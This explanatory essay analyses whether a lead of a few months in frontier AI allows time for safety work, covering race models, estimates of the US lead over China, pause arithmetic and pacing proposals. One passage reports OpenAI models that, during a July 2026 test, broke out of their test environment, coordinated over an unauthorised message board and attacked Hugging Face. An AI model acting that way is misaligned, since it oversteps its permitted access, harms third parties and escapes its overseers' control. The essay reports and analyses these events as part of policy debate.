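# Whether a lead of a few months in frontier AI leaves room for safety work, and what the race for the atomic bomb shows about it

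## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and several competitors in China. Safety work lowers the chance of serious harm from an AI system. Much of it resembles ordinary engineering, such as testing a model before release, monitoring what it does, and guarding it against thieves and against users who want help with a cyberattack. The least settled part is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

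AI companies race one another, and so do their governments. The leader is the developer or country that is ahead, the follower is the one next behind it, and the lead is the time between them. In policy debates, "the lead" usually means the United States' lead over China. The gaps between American companies matter as much, since a company well ahead of China may have an American rival only weeks behind it. As a rough guide to the size of a lead, Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports the common view that open models, which anyone can download, trail OpenAI's closed ones by three to six months.

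In a close race, even a brief slowdown would let the follower overtake the leader. Spending a lead means slowing down to do safety work and accepting that the follower catches up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "burning a lead" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. A single company can pace itself, but most people who now use the word want the whole field to do it together.

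AI developers and governments often argue that whoever is ahead can afford to slow down and make its systems safe, while a close race leaves no time for that. The argument needs four premises:

1. The leader is ahead by some months, and knows it.
2. It can slow down by about that much without the follower overtaking it.
3. The safety work it does in that time lowers the risk materially.
4. The leader would use the time for safety work.

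The second premise fails in a close race. The leader may know it is ahead by a week or two, and an extra month of safety work would be as useful as ever, but it cannot take the month and stay in front. A long lead makes only the second premise hold. It doesn't show that a few months of research would make a dangerous system safe, or that a company would spend those months on research rather than on its next product. A case for lengthening the American lead must also establish both of these points to show that the lead will make anyone safer.

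### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intellect. He describes a "race dynamic". As the reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, if several projects are close to building such a machine and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. In Bostrom's model, a team's performance depends on its capability, which covers both ability and luck, and is reduced by its safety precautions.

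A little algebra brings out what the model implies about leads. Take the simplest version, in which the penalty is just subtracted. Let the leader and the follower have capabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂, and let their precautions cost them *s*₁ and *s*₂. The leader stays in front as long as *c*₁ − *s*₁ > *c*₂ − *s*₂, or in other words as long as

*s*₁ < (*c*₁ − *c*₂) + *s*₂.

If the follower takes no precautions, the only time the leader has for safety work is its lead, and that time shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. Each precaution the follower takes gives the leader room for one more, so the model supports seeking an agreement between them as well as a long lead.

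The model is crude, as *Superintelligence 28* points out. If precautions brought a team no benefit, it would take none, even without a rival. But the winner has to live with the system it built, which may be worthless if the team did no safety work. Such a team would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning something worth having. On this view, a close race leads to less safety work than one would want, but it may still leave some time for it. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same guide, doubts that safety and capability trade off so neatly, since customers may reward careful firms and some safety work may make a product better.

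In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that publishing source code and research results could make the race so close that winning would be incompatible with "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance". Developers could still use safety methods that do neither, even in a close race, so a lead matters for the methods that slow them down or limit performance.

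Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, turned the argument into a national strategy in his book-length *Situational Awareness*, released on June 4, 2024. *Situational Awareness* predicted, as Kannegieter (2024) recounts, that AI able to do complex knowledge work at least as well as people would arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects a period of explosive progress to follow, and treats the democracies' lead over China as the margin of error for getting through it. A country with a healthy lead, such as two years, could use part of it for safety. For example, it could delay by six months during this period to get more assurance that its systems were safe, or devote a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of two months, he thinks, the United States would have no margin for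 safety and would almost certainly race.

A six-month delay for safety work would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and all of a six-month lead, and a three-month lead could not cover it. Aschenbrenner also thinks it plausible that in a fast enough explosion a lead of mere months would be militarily decisive. If he is right, giving up those months could mean giving up a decisive military advantage. He has little hope for a safety treaty, because in a tight race either side could abandon it and win. He proposes pulling clearly ahead first and then offering China a deal.

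In this form, the argument recommends moving fast now in order to be cautious later. Anthropic takes a related position in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power, which they should not squander. Carlsmith cautions that a developer that uses its lead for safety work has only as much time as the lead provides, which might not be much if everyone is racing, even in the hope of gaining a lead to use this way.

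### What changed in 2026

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, urged a pause in training the largest models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection was to the third premise, that safety researchers could make good use of the extra time, and it would have held however long anyone's lead had been.

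By September 2026, when Amodei published that essay, he had changed his mind for two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which in turn speed up the next round. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Amodei says that progress across the industry began to accelerate drastically around that summer, and he fears that such progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

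The other reason was an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The independent evaluator METR found that many copies had worked together. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents traded messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days.

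The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July incident cannot confirm this fear, which is about future models. But it does answer his old question, because researchers now have models that misbehave in ways worth studying. He describes them as an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

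Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. A lead of three to six months is too short to provide that time. He proposes coordinated pacing, rather than Anthropic simply using up its own lead, in three steps that begin with outside evaluators inside each company and end with an attempt at agreement with China. He argues that the United States could do this without losing its lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence on how carefully others behave but also speeds up the whole field.

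Many of his colleagues and competitors had already said something similar. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures, a little under half from Anthropic. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

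This argument differs from Aschenbrenner's, although both are about gaining time. If all the frontier developers slow down together, nobody has to be ahead, so the first two premises are no longer needed. The difficulty is then reaching an agreement and checking that everyone keeps it. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy, and gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and a better position in the world that survives may not be worth that. Two countries in this position could both hold back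 or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. The example assumes that both governments take the risk seriously, and Carlsmith grants that a government that did not would rush regardless.

Critics objected to Amodei's essay on several grounds. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the follower gains whatever the leader gives up. The website If Anyone Builds It makes a more radical objection, treating the third premise as hopeless. It argues that researchers understand so little of what goes on inside AI systems that it does not matter who builds superintelligence first, or how careful they mean to be. If that is right, a lead of two years is no more useful than a lead of two months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is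 winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions the fourth premise by asking whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

### Why the atomic bomb comes up

Both sides of this debate often invoke nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. His model for using a lead is American nuclear policy, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime, backed by American military power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the July statement, draws a warning from the same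 project. In remarks reported by Axios, he says fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

The American and German bomb programmes of 1939 to 1945 are a natural example because they are the best-known case of a democracy racing a dictatorship for a dangerous technology. Many of the scientists on the American side joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

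## What a lead is and how large it is now

The scientists who joined the American bomb programme had to guess how far Germany had got. AI developers know more about their rivals, because anyone can buy access to the latest model from Anthropic or OpenAI, download one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run the same tests on all of them. So the first premise of the argument, that the leader is ahead by some months and knows it, should be measurable. People who measured the American lead over China in 2026 put it anywhere from almost nothing to eight months, though some of them were measuring different things.

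### Five kinds of lead

A capability lead is the time the follower would need to match what the leader's models can do today. Analysts can't measure that time in advance, so they estimate how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. Most of these estimates compare released models. The two figures agree only if the follower takes as long to make the same progress as the leader did.

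Companies also have unreleased models, because they test and use a new model themselves for a while before they sell it. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, lists a cancelled release among OpenAI's recent setbacks. Outsiders can't measure a lead in unreleased models, but it is the lead that matters most for safety, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

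A compute lead is an advantage in the computing power available for training and running AI, measured as a ratio rather than in months. Computing power also limits how many AI systems a country can run at once, so a country can lead in that number even when its rival's models are equally good. Parrack points out that a country with nine times the compute could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

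Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two scenarios for that year, treats model intelligence as the most important front of the competition with China. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster, at home and abroad. American companies are already helping China do so. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open models are widely used across the American economy. It attributes this to the models being cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

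A slowdown shrinks some of these leads faster than others. A developer that stops training for three months loses about three months of its capability lead but keeps its chips. This is why arguments that the United States can slow down without falling behind rely so heavily on compute.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one of the most widely used measures. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in the version of March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. To turn a gap in points into time, one divides it by the speed at which the best score has been rising:

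months = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points gained per year).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch's newsletter gave it a score of 174 two days later. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September Epoch had put the trend at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap comes to about 4.3 months (12 × 5 ÷ 14). At that rate, Anthropic could have stopped work until the middle of March 2027 before OpenAI caught up. But on November 17, Hong (2026) reported for Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied Anthropic's, so the lead had lasted at most eight days.

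GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, so it must have been nearly ready when Fable 5.2 was released. The calculation therefore compared Anthropic's newest model with one that OpenAI was about to replace. Companies release their models at different times, and whichever company released last tends to look months ahead.

The same thing happens between closed and open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap without using a trend. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale that combines several tests, and looks up the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December, was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot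 published the weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew because the count goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot had already unveiled Kimi on October 23, and counted to that day, the lag was 52 days.

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so anyone measuring the lead must also choose which scores to compare. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that comparing the follower with the frontier model scoring just above it makes the gap look short, because that model came out later, while using the one just below makes the gap look long. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines through both sides' scores and compare those. Raschka uses the first frontier model to match or exceed the follower's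 score, so his figures tend to make the gap look short.

A smooth line can also mislead, because the speed of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. One possible reason is that the frontier has recently been moving faster than its long-run trend. When progress speeds up, the same gap in points equals fewer months, so a leader's lead in time can shrink even if its lead in capability stays the same.

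Mozilla gets a similar figure from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models had therefore reached the open models' level about 4.4 months earlier (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). But open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would need about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level. The 3.1-month figure is more relevant to a leader deciding how long it can pause.

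The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's data from the end of 2025 put GPT-5.2 at 152, with an uncertainty range from 149 to 157. At 14 points a year, that range covers about seven months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since given the index better-justified ranges and a way to compare two models directly. Even so, a five-point lead is a small one to plan around.

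### A country's lead and a company's

On November 17 the top two American companies were level, but the United States was as far ahead of China as it had been a week earlier. If Anthropic alone had then slowed down, OpenAI would have passed it with its next release. The American lead over China would have stayed about the same, because OpenAI would have kept working. A country can use its lead for safety work only if all of its companies near the front slow down.

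Companies further back may have no lead over China. Franzen reports that in October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's index until November 9, so whether OpenAI was ahead of China in October depended on the index used.

### How far ahead of China the United States is

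Two government bodies test Chinese models as they come out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs each model through its own benchmarks and compares the results with those of earlier American models. It did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on cyberattacks. For *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack.

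| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models since 2023, on the Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Top American and Chinese models, citing others' estimates | "At least several months" |
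| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models since January, on the Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a model of similar overall ability | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Parrack, October 2026 | American and Chinese AI research and development | A "few" months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, by date of equal score | 93 days |
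| AISI, December 2026 | Open and closed models on cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months in July, broadly the same since |

The lead may have shrunk during 2026, but the drop from eight months to three is weak evidence of that because the rows compare different models on different tests. When Epoch AI repeated its own measurement, the result changed little. It put the best open models three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in its later figure.

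The measured size of the lead depends more on the choice of test than on the date. On the mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models. It solved 97.8% of the problems from a Stanford student competition, while Mythos Preview solved 95%. But these benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish between frontier models. CAISI also has a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's maker had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on this test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

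Other models show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen.

Percentages are an even worse guide to time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same measure are rising. Near the top of a test, a small difference in score can mean a long delay.

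The reaction to Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how much one favorable test can influence perceptions of the American lead. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead, citing its rank above Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a user sees on a website. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that Moonshot itself admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience".

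The American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs. According to The Decoder, the weak cyber results fit that accusation. A distilled model might well do better on familiar kinds of question than on long, unusual tasks, because it learns from a limited sample of another model's answers. But a model can have this profile for other reasons, including training aimed at the benchmarks, so the test results don't show whether Moonshot used distillation.

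Several of the estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than China with America. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because the best open models today are Chinese. Raschka finds that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier at the start of December, about three months further back than Kimi. The closed frontier is also American, so that lag is not a gap between countries. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, tests of their open models make China look further behind than it is. American companies also hold models back, which makes China look closer than it is. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

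Testers also disagree on whether the gap is wider in dangerous skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds open models further behind in cyber than Epoch found them to be in general. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a February model on cyberattacks but only a December model overall.

The best Chinese models anyone can test appear to be three to eight months behind the best American ones, and probably closer to eight on work that doesn't resemble a public benchmark. CAISI's private tests are the strongest evidence for the longer figures, though they are older than Raschka's. Applied to countries, the premise is right that the leader is ahead by some months, but it is less clear that the leader knows by how much. A government that plans a six-month slowdown because it thinks it has a six-month lead may have a lead of only three months.

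### Nine to one in compute

Parrack argues that the lead of a few months in models matters less than it seems to, because the real American advantage is in compute. He puts that advantage at about 9 to 1 over China and calls it a lead of several years. If China can steal or copy American models or secrets, he writes, a lead in models is "functionally illusory".

He also calculates how the ratio would affect the number of AI systems each side can run. In his example, China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If China spends half of its compute on research, it has 0.5 left to run AI systems. An American research effort of the same size would leave 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes America needs only one such effort. If three companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, America would have 7.5 left, still 15 times as much.

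The advantage is smaller for any single company. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He considers the objection that China could pool its compute while America could not. In that case, an American company with a third of its country's compute would have three times as much as all of China, but one with less than a ninth would have less than China.

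The national ratio also depends on what is counted. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Those figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. In another study it cites, America has about 11 times China's compute, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies have also trained models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Smuggled chips are hard to count, so China may have more compute than a ratio of 9 to 1 implies. Even if the true ratio were half that, America would have a large compute lead, though how much research time it could provide has to be calculated separately.

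### Whether the lead could grow to a year or two

In May 2026, Anthropic made the more ambitious claim that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 if they act soon. They would have to stop chip smuggling, close off the foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have plenty of talent but too little compute, and have kept up only through these loopholes. It notes that executives at leading Chinese companies themselves name the shortage of compute as a main constraint.

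At 14 points a year, Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months would be 14 to 28 points on Epoch's index. The best open models have recently trailed by 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the American lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and never exceeded 14 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range would be close to that maximum, and most of the range exceeds it. Anthropic gives the range as part of a hypothetical scenario and does not derive it from data. It also competes with Chinese developers and would profit from rules that hold them back. That is a reason to want a calculation, though it doesn't make the claim false.

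There are some signs that the lead could grow, as Anthropic wants. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. That would be three times Raschka's figure but still less than a year. The present gap looks much like the one in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and the company expects both sides to skimp on safety.

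Whether a much longer lead is possible depends on where Chinese capability comes from. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide that capability into a home-grown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that China gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the American part is large, closing those channels could lengthen the lead well beyond today's few months. China would also slow down when America does, so a pause would shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause. If most of the capability is home-grown, China would keep advancing at its own speed in either case.

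## How a lead turns into time, and how it is lost

How long a leader can slow down depends on the size of its lead and on how fast each side moves in the meantime. Let speed 1 be the leader's normal speed, at which it makes one month of progress every month. As long as the follower is moving faster than the leader,

time until overtaken = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed).

Six months is near the middle of the estimates of the American lead over China. If the follower also moves at speed 1 and the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after 6 months (6 ÷ 1). If the leader continues at half speed, the follower catches up after 12 months (6 ÷ 0.5).

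Half speed doubles the time, but it does not increase the delay gained, which is how much later a dangerous level of capability arrives because of the slowdown. In 12 months at half speed, the leader makes six months of progress and ends up six months behind where it would have been. A full stop of six months leaves it just as far behind. In general,

delay gained = time until overtaken × (1 − leader's speed),

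and against an equally fast follower the answer is always the gap itself.

The choice of speed matters more when the danger is close. Suppose the dangerous level is three months of progress away. A leader moving at half speed reaches it in six months instead of three, so it gains three months and keeps half its lead. To gain the other three months, it would have to stop there.

### When the follower is copying

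The calculations so far assume that the follower keeps its old speed whatever the leader does. But if 70% of the follower's progress comes from its own work and the rest from copying the leader, it slows to 70% of its old speed when the leader stops, and a six-month gap takes about 8.6 months to close (6 ÷ 0.7). If the leader only slows to half speed, the follower still gets half of what it used to copy and moves at 85% of its old speed.

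| Leader | Follower's speed | Time until overtaken | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stops | 0.7 | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Half speed | 0.85 | 17.1 months | 8.6 months |

The delay gained is now the gap divided by the home-grown share, and it again doesn't depend on the speed the leader chooses. With a three-month gap, every figure in the last two columns would be half as large.

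Nobody has measured how much of China's progress is home-grown, but an estimate published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, implies a figure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have less to distil and fewer new algorithms to use. This implies that China would move at between a third and two-thirds of its normal speed, on average, during the halt. The blog post *America First* goes further, suggesting that pacing American models alone might be enough to slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

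One way to copy a leader is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which requires only access to the leader's product. In February, according to TokenFeed, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation comes from a competitor, but the number of accounts suggests that the practice is hard to stop one account at a time. Companies can also copy published methods, and American companies do so too. *America First* notes that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that American companies now rely on.

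Assuming a constant speed of 0.7 for the follower may favour the leader too much. When a pause begins, the leader's best models are still six months ahead, and the follower can keep learning from them until it catches up. Copying would speed the follower through most of the gap and stop helping only near the end, so the leader might lose its lead in little more than six months. The follower would then be on its own, and if the dangerous level lies further on, it would approach that level more slowly than before. A pause could therefore delay the follower's arrival there by more time than it keeps the leader in front.

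A leader can also protect its lead by selling its new models later, or not at all, which makes distillation harder. But if the company keeps developing those models internally at full speed, it will still reach the dangerous level on the original date.

### Theft

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If China stole the weights of the best American model, both the gap in the formula and the resulting time would fall to zero. The leader would keep whatever advantage it had in chips, plus the days or weeks China needed to get the model running. If China stole only the algorithms, it would still have to train a model, but could do it faster.

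Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of model weights would leave American companies with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". His main example is a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when the cybersecurity startup Hacktron took control of two employee accounts and reached the company's internal code. Companies may guard their weights better than their code. But Hacktron is a startup, and a state's hackers have far more time and money. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, writes that the frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

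Poor security can strengthen the case for slowing down. If a company races to a very capable model with weak security, a rival may steal it almost at once. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave America with a larger lead when it matters. A company with a six-month lead over an equally fast rival would lose half of it by delaying for three months. But if it used those months to secure its weights against theft, it would reach the dangerous level of capability three months before its rival, rather than losing the whole lead to theft.

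This works only if the security is in place in time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that staying near a dangerous level also gives thieves longer to take what the company already has. A company that pauses without working on security could lose its lead and have its weights stolen too.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula treats a month of progress as a fixed amount, but recursive self-improvement would make progress faster each month. Suppose AI doubles the leader's speed every six months, starting from today's speed, and the follower takes the same path six months later. The follower always stays six months behind on the calendar, but the leader's advantage, measured in months of progress at today's speed, grows from six after half a year to 12 after a year and 24 after 18 months.

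If the leader stopped at that point, a follower that sped up just as the leader had would catch up in six months. A follower still moving at today's speed would need two years. To speed up in the same way, the follower would need AI systems as good at research as the leader's were six months earlier, and enough computing power to run them. China might get the systems by copying, but the computing power depends on chips.

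The doubling is an invented example, but some acceleration has begun. METR investigated Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

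METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more compute to test their ideas. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow the loop more than one would expect from METR's figure, and a country short of chips would find it harder to repeat the acceleration, even with good models.

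Faster progress also makes mistakes more serious. A leader moving at four times today's speed that spends five months of a six-month lead on safety work still has one month left, worth four months of progress at today's speed. If it had overestimated its lead by two months, its rival would be ahead by that much instead. A report by RAND describes how such an advantage could become permanent. Better AI brings in more money and wider use, which help fund still better AI, until the country behind can no longer catch up through policy or competition. In that case, spending a month too long on safety work could set the leader back by far more than a month.

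### How much delay a pause gains

Even without a rival, a six-month pause may delay danger by much less than six months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains why, using the example of a pause on large training runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, the same money buys a much more powerful model than before. Progress is then faster than usual until developers have used up the backlog of improvements, which the essay calls an overhang. If work outside the training runs had continued at half the normal rate of progress, a six-month pause would leave a three-month backlog, and the final delay would be only three months.

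The timing of a pause also matters. The essay argues that safety work achieves most in a "critical window", when models are close enough to the dangerous level for researchers to learn from them but have not yet crossed it. A pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. If the backlog is still speeding up progress when the window opens, developers pass through it faster than they would have without the pause. The essay therefore argues for a long slowdown that covers the whole window rather than a short stop before it. But the overhang grows during the slowdown, which makes it cheaper for others to reach the forbidden level and more tempting for developers to break the rules.

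Which work a company pauses can matter more than how long the pause lasts. The essay estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development compute, so pausing only those runs would leave the other 90% in use.

The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify this. On December 1, 2026, Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled several measures from the essay Amodei had published the day before. The most important is a waiting period. At present, a company can immediately use a newly finished model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that companies should have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period. During the wait, the company's researchers would have to work with older models.

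Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the wait applies again to every new model between the two milestones. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

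By contrast, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly low. Even if the true figure were a week, the company would have held up its most visible project for six weeks to get it. A 14-day wait sounds milder but gains several times as much time, because it slows the feedback from each model to the next.

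These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so under the proposal a company that improved its models in many small steps might hardly have to wait. If only one company adopts the rule, its rivals determine when the dangerous level arrives. OpenAI was level with Anthropic in November, so Anthropic's two weeks would do little for the field as a whole unless OpenAI waited as well.

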